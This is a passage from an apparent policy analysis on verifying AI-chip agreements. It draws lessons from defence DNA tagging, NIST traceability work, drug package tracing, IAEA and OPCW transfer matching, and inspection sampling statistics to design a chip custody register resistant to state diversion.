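From November 2012, DLA instead required suppliers to mark microcircuits with plant DNA from one company, Applied DNA Sciences. Suppliers could mix the DNA into their ink or apply it invisibly, and a laboratory could later identify it from a swab.

In the trials, one maker marked about 14,000 parts and an overseas factory marked more than 350,000. DLA says that an independent laboratory tried to defeat the marks and failed, and that it authenticated every swab from a trial run.

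But each mark was unique to a supplier, so it could show which company had sold a microcircuit but could not distinguish that microcircuit from thousands of others. This traceability without serialisation helps DLA find the seller of a bad part, but it would not help an inspector find 24 missing chips.

Suppliers disliked the requirement, and DLA had to reimburse them for the annual licence. In December 2014 it stopped asking suppliers to mark parts and gave the job to its own laboratory in Ohio, as Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components* reported. This was cheaper and simpler, but the marks no longer provided evidence about a part's journey from the factory to DLA. If a counterfeit got past DLA's checks on arrival, the laboratory would give it a genuine mark.

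The technology also depended on one company, Applied DNA Sciences, which DLA still considered the only qualified source in 2021 (DLA, 2021). The company left the tagging business in February 2025 (Applied DNA Sciences, *APDN Sharpens Strategic Focus*), after sales that Securing Industry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business* describes as volatile. In April 2026, DLA asked industry for new or alternative ways to trace individual microcircuits to their vendor once they are out of their packaging (DLA, 2026).

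Nobody seems to have defeated the DNA tags themselves. The weak point was the supplier, so an agreement meant to last for decades should avoid any tag that only one firm can make or read.

### Linking one firm's records to the next

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the records instead of the parts. Most manufacturers already track their products internally, but in formats that other firms can't easily read or check. Pease, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Traceability*, drafted a framework to connect them:

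1. A factory gives a part a lasting identifier and writes a "make" record.
2. Each later event gets its own record. The main types are "assemble", "ship", "receive" and "employ", which means putting the product to use.
3. Each new record contains a link to the one before it. The link can include a short digital summary, *hᵢ = H(recordᵢ)*, which changes if anyone changes the record.
4. A buyer follows the links back to the factory, recalculates each summary and checks that it matches.

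This makes it hard to change past entries unnoticed, but it doesn't catch an entry that was false when it was written. If a host removes three servers from the example shipment, puts dummies in their crates and records 1,250 servers as received, every summary will still match. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that traceability "relies on the integrity of individual contributors". They also assume that the identifier stays reliably tied to the item, which is no longer true if someone moves the sticker.

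The final version of *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, appeared in September 2026. Its framework doesn't require a central database and lets firms disclose only what others need to know. The software that demonstrates the framework was still under review that month, according to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chip companies, objected that the draft left out distributors and firms, such as Nvidia, that design chips but don't make them. It also feared that customers could use the records to identify a company's suppliers or poach its engineers. It wanted the system to store only links, and to limit "bulk queries" that could reveal how much a company sells and to whom.

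Those limits would make sense in commerce but would defeat the purpose of a treaty register. An inspector has to know how many chips a company made and where they all went, which is the information the industry wants to keep from other users. The inspectorate would need its own right of access, with strict rules about who else sees the results.

The association also said that chip-level traceability alone "cannot reliably prevent or detect tampering", especially by skilled adversaries with ample resources. It suggested comparing parts with a trusted reference, but considered this too slow and expensive for general use. That is true for a part that sells for a dollar, but the comparison could be affordable for a $31,000 processor, at least on a sample of units.

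NIST has also begun separate work on semiconductors. At a workshop in January 2026, chip makers and large buyers agreed that no company could solve traceability alone. But few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one, and there was no consensus on who should pay. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, said in May that work on a prototype would start within a couple of months and that a workshop on its progress would probably follow in spring 2027. One group's first goal was to agree on a minimum set of data.

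### Fourteen years to trace a box of tablets

Medicines are a better test of whether records work at scale, because a law requires the records. Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in November 2013 and gave the industry ten years to build electronic tracing for individual packages of prescription drugs. Each package carries a product code, serial number, batch number and expiry date in a square barcode. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must pass the data along with the product.

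| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | The act becomes law |
| November 2018 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts to enforce numbering by manufacturers, a year late |
| November 2023 | Original deadline for electronic tracing of packages; the FDA allows another year |
| June 2024 | The FDA exempts small pharmacies until November 2026 |
| October 2024 | The FDA gives other firms that are still connecting their systems new deadlines between May and November 2025 |
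| August 2026 | The FDA extends the exemption for small pharmacies to November 2027 |

The numbering was only a year late. Exchanging the data was much harder because thousands of firms had to connect systems they had bought separately. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reported that package-level tracing has been particularly difficult for smaller pharmacies, which have less money for the necessary systems. The latest exemption covers companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. The agency is still assessing what small pharmacies can manage.

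The FDA also had little leverage, because strict enforcement could have stopped pharmacies from dispensing safe drugs that had incomplete data. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reports that the agency granted the August extension partly to maintain patients' access to drugs. An inspectorate could be stricter with chips in transit, because holding a crate for a week while someone finds a missing record costs money but doesn't leave a patient without medicine.

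Medicines also show how a record can fail when someone in the chain is dishonest. In a lawsuit made public in January 2022, the drug maker Gilead alleged that distributors had sold more than 85,000 bottles of its HIV medicines with forged histories. Some were genuine Gilead bottles that contained the wrong tablets. The law already required sellers to pass on a history, but not yet electronically for each package. Electronic records would make this forgery harder, but scanning a genuine bottle would still not show whether the right tablets were inside.

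### A register of AI chips

Scher and Thiergart propose a chain of custody for AI chips in which firms document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. The proposal is one entry in a long table of possible mechanisms, and they don't specify what the documents should contain or who would check them. They also suggest a register of each chip's owner and location, updated at every sale, and rate it as highly feasible in less than a year.

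That is fast compared with fourteen years for medicines, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because few factories make the most advanced AI chips, whereas the medicines law has to work in tens of thousands of pharmacies. AI chips already have serial numbers, and the H100 has a device key that is much harder to copy than a barcode. The chips' high price also makes careful checks affordable. If a proper check cost $10, doing one at each of six handovers would add 0.2 per cent to the price of an H100, but would cost three times as much as a $20 box of tablets.

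A basic register of new chips therefore seems plausible within a year, if governments insist on it. Registering existing chips would take longer, since Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions already in use. The NIST workshop also suggests that it would be a mistake to design a perfect shared system first. An inspectorate could start with a short list of required data and let each firm keep its own software.

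Honesty is harder to obtain. The medicines law and the defence rules rely on most participants wanting to keep fakes out, and on the state punishing those who don't. Under an agreement between states, the state itself may cheat. It could order a chip factory, a haulier and a data centre to record the same false story, so that their records agree. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary willing to spend billions of dollars on evading verification, and say that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary.

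Such a lie is easy to hide during production, because factories normally discard some of what they make. Bernstein and colleagues list the diversion of failed chips and secret overproduction among the threats to ordinary electronics. If 70 per cent of chip dies work, a factory has to make about 14,300 to get 10,000 good ones. Recording 24 good dies as failures would raise the failure rate from 30.0 to about 30.2 per cent, a change too small to notice. Those 24 chips would never appear in the register, which would still look complete and consistent from the first entry.

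Custody records therefore have to start with the die, before testing, and inspectors have to witness the destruction of dies that fail. Alongside custody records, Scher and Thiergart list physical inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories, including inventory audits and staff interviews. Without these measures, the records are of little use against a state.

Records still make cheating riskier. Each firm that has to falsify its books increases the number of people who know about the cheating, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. If the missing chips turn up later, a signed false entry also links a named company to the deception.

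The most trustworthy entries come from organizations that the host government can't command. For an H100 in China, these include the records of the Taiwanese factory that made the die and Nvidia's record of the first sale. They can't show where the chip went afterwards, but they give the inspector a starting count that doesn't depend on the Chinese government. An inspector in the United States has less independent evidence, because Nvidia is under US jurisdiction, though the Taiwanese factory is not. If a state's own companies design, manufacture and use a chip, the state can command every firm that writes an entry, so the inspector would have to count the dies at the factory.

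## Comparing the sender's records with the receiver's

A shipment creates a record at each end of the journey, and an inspector can compare the two. The shipper-receiver difference is the gap between what the sender records as sent and what the receiver records as arrived:

*difference = quantity sent − quantity received*

The IAEA gives the example of a drum of uranium oxide that the sender lists at 100 kg and the receiver measures at 95 kg. The difference of 5 kg is positive, so it is a loss. A negative difference would be a gain.

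### How nuclear inspectors follow a transfer

When a state exports more than a small amount of uranium or plutonium, the standard IAEA procedure is roughly this:

1. The exporting state notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The notice covers the quantity, the dates, the destination and the point at which the importing state becomes responsible. Inspectors can then measure the material and seal it.
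2. The importing state says when it expects the material and when it plans to unpack it, so that inspectors can be there.
3. Each state reports the change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month.
4. The receiver enters the sender's figure, takes its own measurement and reports any difference separately.
5. The IAEA pairs the sender's report with the receiver's and asks about any that it can't pair.

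Either state must send a special report within 72 hours if it suspects a loss on the way or if the shipment is significantly late. States have 30 days to answer questions about ordinary reports.

*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) explains that the receiver starts with the sender's figure because this makes the reports easier to pair. A match therefore shows that both reports describe the same batch, but only a new measurement can confirm the batch's weight.

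Two good scales can give slightly different weights for the same drum, so inspectors typically investigate only differences larger than two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. A thief could take a little from each drum and stay below that threshold. To catch this, accountants add up the differences over many transfers. Suppose the random error is 1 kg per drum and someone takes 0.5 kg from each. After *k* drums, 0.5*k* kg is missing, but the random error in the total is only √*k* kg. After 36 drums, the loss is 18 kg, three times the error of 6 kg. A receiver's scale that always read slightly low would produce the same pattern, so inspectors also have to check the scales.

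### Half a million transfers a year

In 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 500,000 transfers a year, according to Gilligan and colleagues. Its software could match about 95 per cent of transfers within a country but only 25 per cent of those between countries. Even if every transfer had been domestic, staff would have had to match 25,000 a year by hand.

Inaccurate reports, rather than late ones, were the main cause of delay. Two sites may give the same batch different names or use different codes for the same material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so a sender may report a transfer that the receiver does not. In one training case that Gilligan and colleagues used, a ship broke down and returned to port after the exporting state had reported the export.

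The IAEA sends states a list of unmatched imports every quarter and a further statement twice a year. Gilligan and colleagues warn that entries become harder to resolve the longer they stay open, and say states shouldn't leave them for years or even decades. They recommend that each country have one permanent contact address so that questions don't get lost when an official changes jobs.

### Why lists of chips can disagree

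The IAEA expects a difference of zero when it checks records of countable items. Chips are countable, so any difference between the sender's and receiver's records needs an explanation. For nuclear material that has to be measured, measurement error can explain small gaps. At a uranium fuel factory, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent when it compares the books with the stock. The same allowance on the example shipment would be 30 chips, enough to hide three missing servers.

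Even when both sites report honestly, their records can disagree because of timing. While the lorries are on the road, the sender may have removed 10,000 chips from its records but the next site won't have added them yet, so the national total appears to drop by 10,000. The simplest solution is to keep the chips on the sender's account, marked as in transit, until the next site confirms their arrival.

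Wrong serial numbers are harder to interpret. If a clerk mistypes one number in a thousand, ten of the 10,000 entries will be wrong. A typing error and a substitution both look like one missing chip and one unknown chip, so someone has to examine the chip to tell which occurred. Nuclear accountants have a related problem with batch names. In *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names*, Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) looked at linking those names to the numbers on the containers.

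A repair before departure can also cause a mismatch if it gives a chip a new board number and the sender copies the old number from the register. The device key in the die will still match. Repairs can't explain a change made in transit, because nobody should have opened the crates.

Consignments may also split. If one of the 14 containers goes to a different facility, the sender will have recorded one shipment of 10,000 chips, and the two receivers will have recorded about 9,286 and 714. Matching the records crate by crate avoids this problem, since each crate has only one destination.

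### A matching procedure for chips

The two sites would record the same fields, so that software could compare them:

| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Shipment | Shipment number, sender, receiver, planned and actual dates |
| Container | Container number, seal number, times of sealing and opening |
| Crate | Crate number, seal number, times of sealing and opening |
| Server | Chassis serial number, number of modules |
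| Chip | Fused number, device key, board number, working or broken, amount of memory |

The procedure could then work like this:

1. The sender files its list with the inspectorate on the day it seals the crates. The receiver gets only the shipment, container and crate numbers.
2. The receiver counts the containers and crates on arrival and reports the result within 24 hours.
3. The receiver reads the chips and files its own list without seeing the sender's. Reading all of them could take about 20 working days.
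4. Software compares the lists and sorts the differences into classes.
5. Staff follow up everything that doesn't match.

Withholding the sender's chip list prevents a careless receiver from copying it instead of reading the chips. This differs from nuclear practice, where the receiver begins with the sender's figures.

*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn et al., 2019) offers a partial model for the fourth step. Its software gives each pair of nuclear reports a score that starts at 1 and falls with differences in mass, date and number of items. Pairs above a threshold count as matched, and weaker ones as partly matched. The prototype also keeps old versions of corrected records, so nobody can rewrite them unnoticed. It uses a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to change, but Frazar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could also provide the scores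 and immediate matching.

Their tolerances would be too loose for chips. If the score fell in proportion to the missing items, a shipment missing 24 of its 10,000 chips would still score 0.998. Staff could use a score to decide which case to look at first, but they shouldn't use it to close one. The prototype also allows 60 days between dispatch and receipt, 27 days more than the example journey takes and far longer than the 10,000 chips would need for a prohibited training run.

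| Class | Typical finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Every identifier is in the expected crate | Close the entry, subject to the inspector's own checks |
| Late | No receipt by the due date | Locate the shipment within 24 hours |
| Clerical error | One digit differs | Read the chip again; correct the record and keep the old version |
| Repair | New board number, same device key | Compare with the repair record |
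| Split shipment | Some crates are at another declared site | Keep the entry open until every crate has arrived |
| Extra chip | The chip is not on the sender's list | Check whether the register places it elsewhere |
| Missing chip | An identifier has no chip | Treat as diversion until the host accounts for it |

An extra chip must never cancel out a missing one, even though the total would then be correct.

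The deadline for explaining a missing chip should depend on how many are missing. At the speed assumed for the example shipment, *m* chips need about 11,600/*m* days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations. A reasonable deadline might be a tenth of that time, up to 30 days. A host would then have 30 days to account for 24 chips, 12 days for 100, and less than two days for a container of 714.

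### American uranium abroad

Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues (2018) report in *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* that the United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. They consider prompt confirmation of receipt a key safeguard. For many years, American agencies had no routine way to confirm where the material was after it was received.

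In 1992 Congress told the agencies to account for the highly enriched uranium, the kind most useful for weapons, that the United States had sent abroad. In their 1993 report, they verified the location of 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7 per cent. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) found that the agencies still had no complete, current inventory. They compared records every year with only five partners, although the country had 27 nuclear cooperation agreements.

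Most of the agreements entitled the United States to inventory data on request, but none required partners to report it systematically, and the agencies had no policy of asking for it. The agencies had a database of exports going back to 1950, but without regular reports from the receivers, it couldn't show where the uranium was now.

This doesn't mean that 93 per cent of the uranium was missing. Officials believed that more than 10,000 kg was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, under adequate protection. The agencies rejected GAO's recommendation to compare records with every partner each year. According to the Arms Control Association, they called comprehensive tracking unwarranted and impractical. The Energy Department pointed to the IAEA's inspections. In the public version of an August 2015 report, GAO was still asking for an inventory of American plutonium around the world.

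Nvidia's sales records could go out of date in the same way. An agreement on chips should therefore require receivers to confirm each arrival and report their stock on a schedule, because a right to ask for this information might go unused.

### Chemical exports that don't match the imports

The OPCW makes a similar comparison every year under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States declare how much they imported and exported of chemicals that have uses in both industry and weapons. The OPCW compares the two sides' totals and finds discrepancies, as the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* explains. OPCW (2022) counts a gap as a "transfer discrepancy" only if it is larger than the amount a state must declare. For chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, that threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

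OPCW (2017) reviewed the causes that states had found for their 2015 discrepancies, and the most common was that countries apply the reporting rules differently. For example, one country may count a chemical in a dilute mixture while its trading partner leaves it out. Their declarations then disagree even though both follow national law. The problem has persisted, and in 2022 the OPCW published guidance to help states find the causes and report them on a standard form. A revision of its *Declarations Handbook* (2022) also added advice on resolving discrepancies.

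If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the sender and receiver record it in different years, so their annual totals can differ even when nothing is missing. Totals can also hide a loss if an unrelated error in the other direction cancels it out.

These discrepancies are poor evidence of cheating because they have many innocent causes. But if they are routine, a real diversion is easier to overlook. Chips have an advantage here because states can exchange lists of individual chips instead of totals, although the states would still have to agree on which components count as a chip.

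### How many chips to check on arrival

Counting crates shows whether any crates are missing, but not whether the right chips are inside. For that, the inspector has to open some of them. Suppose *d* of the *N* chips are missing or false, and the inspector checks *n* at random. The chance of missing every fault is the number of samples that contain only good chips, divided by the number of possible samples:

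*P(no fault found) = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)*

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, the inspector needs the smallest *n* that brings this down to 5 per cent. A close approximation is:

*n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)*

With *N* = 10,000 and *d* = 100, this gives 0.0295 × 9,950.5, or 294 checks. The table also shows how many crates the inspector would have to open on average, and how long this would take at half an hour per server.

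| Missing or false chips | Chips to check | Crates to open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 29 | 14 hours |
| 100 | 294 | 265 | 133 hours |
| 24 | 1,173 | 789 | 395 hours |
| 16 | 1,707 | 970 | 485 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | 1,250 | 625 hours |

Sampling works well against fraud on the scale that Baker had in mind, but at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips, most of the saving in inspection work is lost. The 1,707 sampled chips are only 17 per cent of the shipment but are spread over 78 per cent of the crates.

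Once a server is running, the inspector might as well check all eight chips. This helps a lot if the host has spread the false chips across many servers. The inspector would need to open 213 servers if 16 false chips were in 16 different servers, but 971 if they filled two. A host that understands this will replace whole servers, so the inspector should plan for that.

The calculation assumes that the host cannot predict or influence the selection, or move chips once it knows which ones the inspector has chosen. It also assumes that the sender's list is complete and that the test recognises every fault. If the test recognises only 90 per cent of faults, checking 1,707 chips gives about a 93 per cent chance of finding one of 16, and the inspector needs to check about 1,900 to get back to 95 per cent.

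Using the IAEA's usual "high" level of 90 per cent instead of 95 per cent would reduce the 1,707 checks to 1,340. Its medium and low levels are 50 and 20 per cent.

Checking every crate can be faster than checking a large sample. Opening all 1,250 crates takes 625 hours, compared with about 485 for the sample that would catch two false servers. But workers have to find each sampled crate among the stacks, while in a full check they can take the next one in line. If finding each sampled crate adds more than about nine minutes, the full check is faster. A full check also shows exactly which chips are missing.

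A monitored facility will unpack and start every server anyway, so it should check them all. The same applies at a destruction site. Sampling makes the most sense during storage, when the crates would otherwise stay closed.

### Why chips should have to stay put

A host may tell an inspector that a randomly chosen chip left the day before. This may be true, but the host could say the same about every chip it has diverted. Baker therefore suggests requiring data centres and storage sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them.

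Baker compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations". The operator of a fuel factory, for example, might report each day's receipts and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at random and at short notice, so the operator has to commit to its account before it knows about the inspection. With a similar mailbox for chips, a host couldn't invent a departure after hearing which chips the inspector had chosen. The minimum stay also prevents the host from declaring constant departures in advance.

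The effect depends on how often inspectors visit. If visits are random and come every *v* days on average, the chance of at least one during a stay of *H* days is:

*P(visit) = 1 − e^(−H/v)*

If inspectors visit the warehouse every ten days on average, they have a 95 per cent chance of arriving during the example shipment's thirty-day stay. If the host could move the chips on after three days, the chance would be only 26 per cent.

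A minimum stay must be paired with a maximum journey time, or a host could claim that its chips were still in transit. If every journey takes at most three days and every stay lasts at least thirty, a chip can be in transit for no more than 3/33 of the time, or about 9 per cent. A host that regularly reports a third of the selected chips as in transit must be breaking one of the rules.

The cost would be modest for a data centre, whose chips can keep working during the wait, and higher for a distributor, whose stock would sit idle. The rule also needs exceptions for fires, floods and urgent repairs. An inspector should witness the chips leaving in these cases so that the exceptions aren't used to evade the rule.

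### When one state writes both records

Comparing records works best if the sender and receiver have different interests. A buyer who paid for 10,000 chips will complain about receiving 9,976. But if one state controls both sites, it can replace 24 chips with dummies and order both sites to record 10,000 genuine chips, so the shipper-receiver difference is zero. Withholding the sender's list from the receiver doesn't help, because the state can pass it on.

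How strongly a match suggests honesty depends on how much more likely it is when the sites are honest than when they are cheating. Suppose honest records match 95 per cent of the time at the first attempt. If records match only 10 per cent of the time when a thief acts alone, a match is 9.5 times as likely without a theft, so it is good evidence that nothing is missing. If the state has coordinated both records, they will match every time. A match is then slightly more likely when the state is cheating than when it is honest, because honest clerks sometimes make mistakes.

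To get evidence that the host state can't produce on its own, the inspector has to choose the chips and read them with the inspector's own equipment. The sender's list is still useful because it commits the host state to particular chips before the inspector selects any.

Records of transfers between countries are harder to falsify because both governments have to keep matching false records. But an exporting country may want to help an ally build a secret cluster, which would give both governments a reason to do so.
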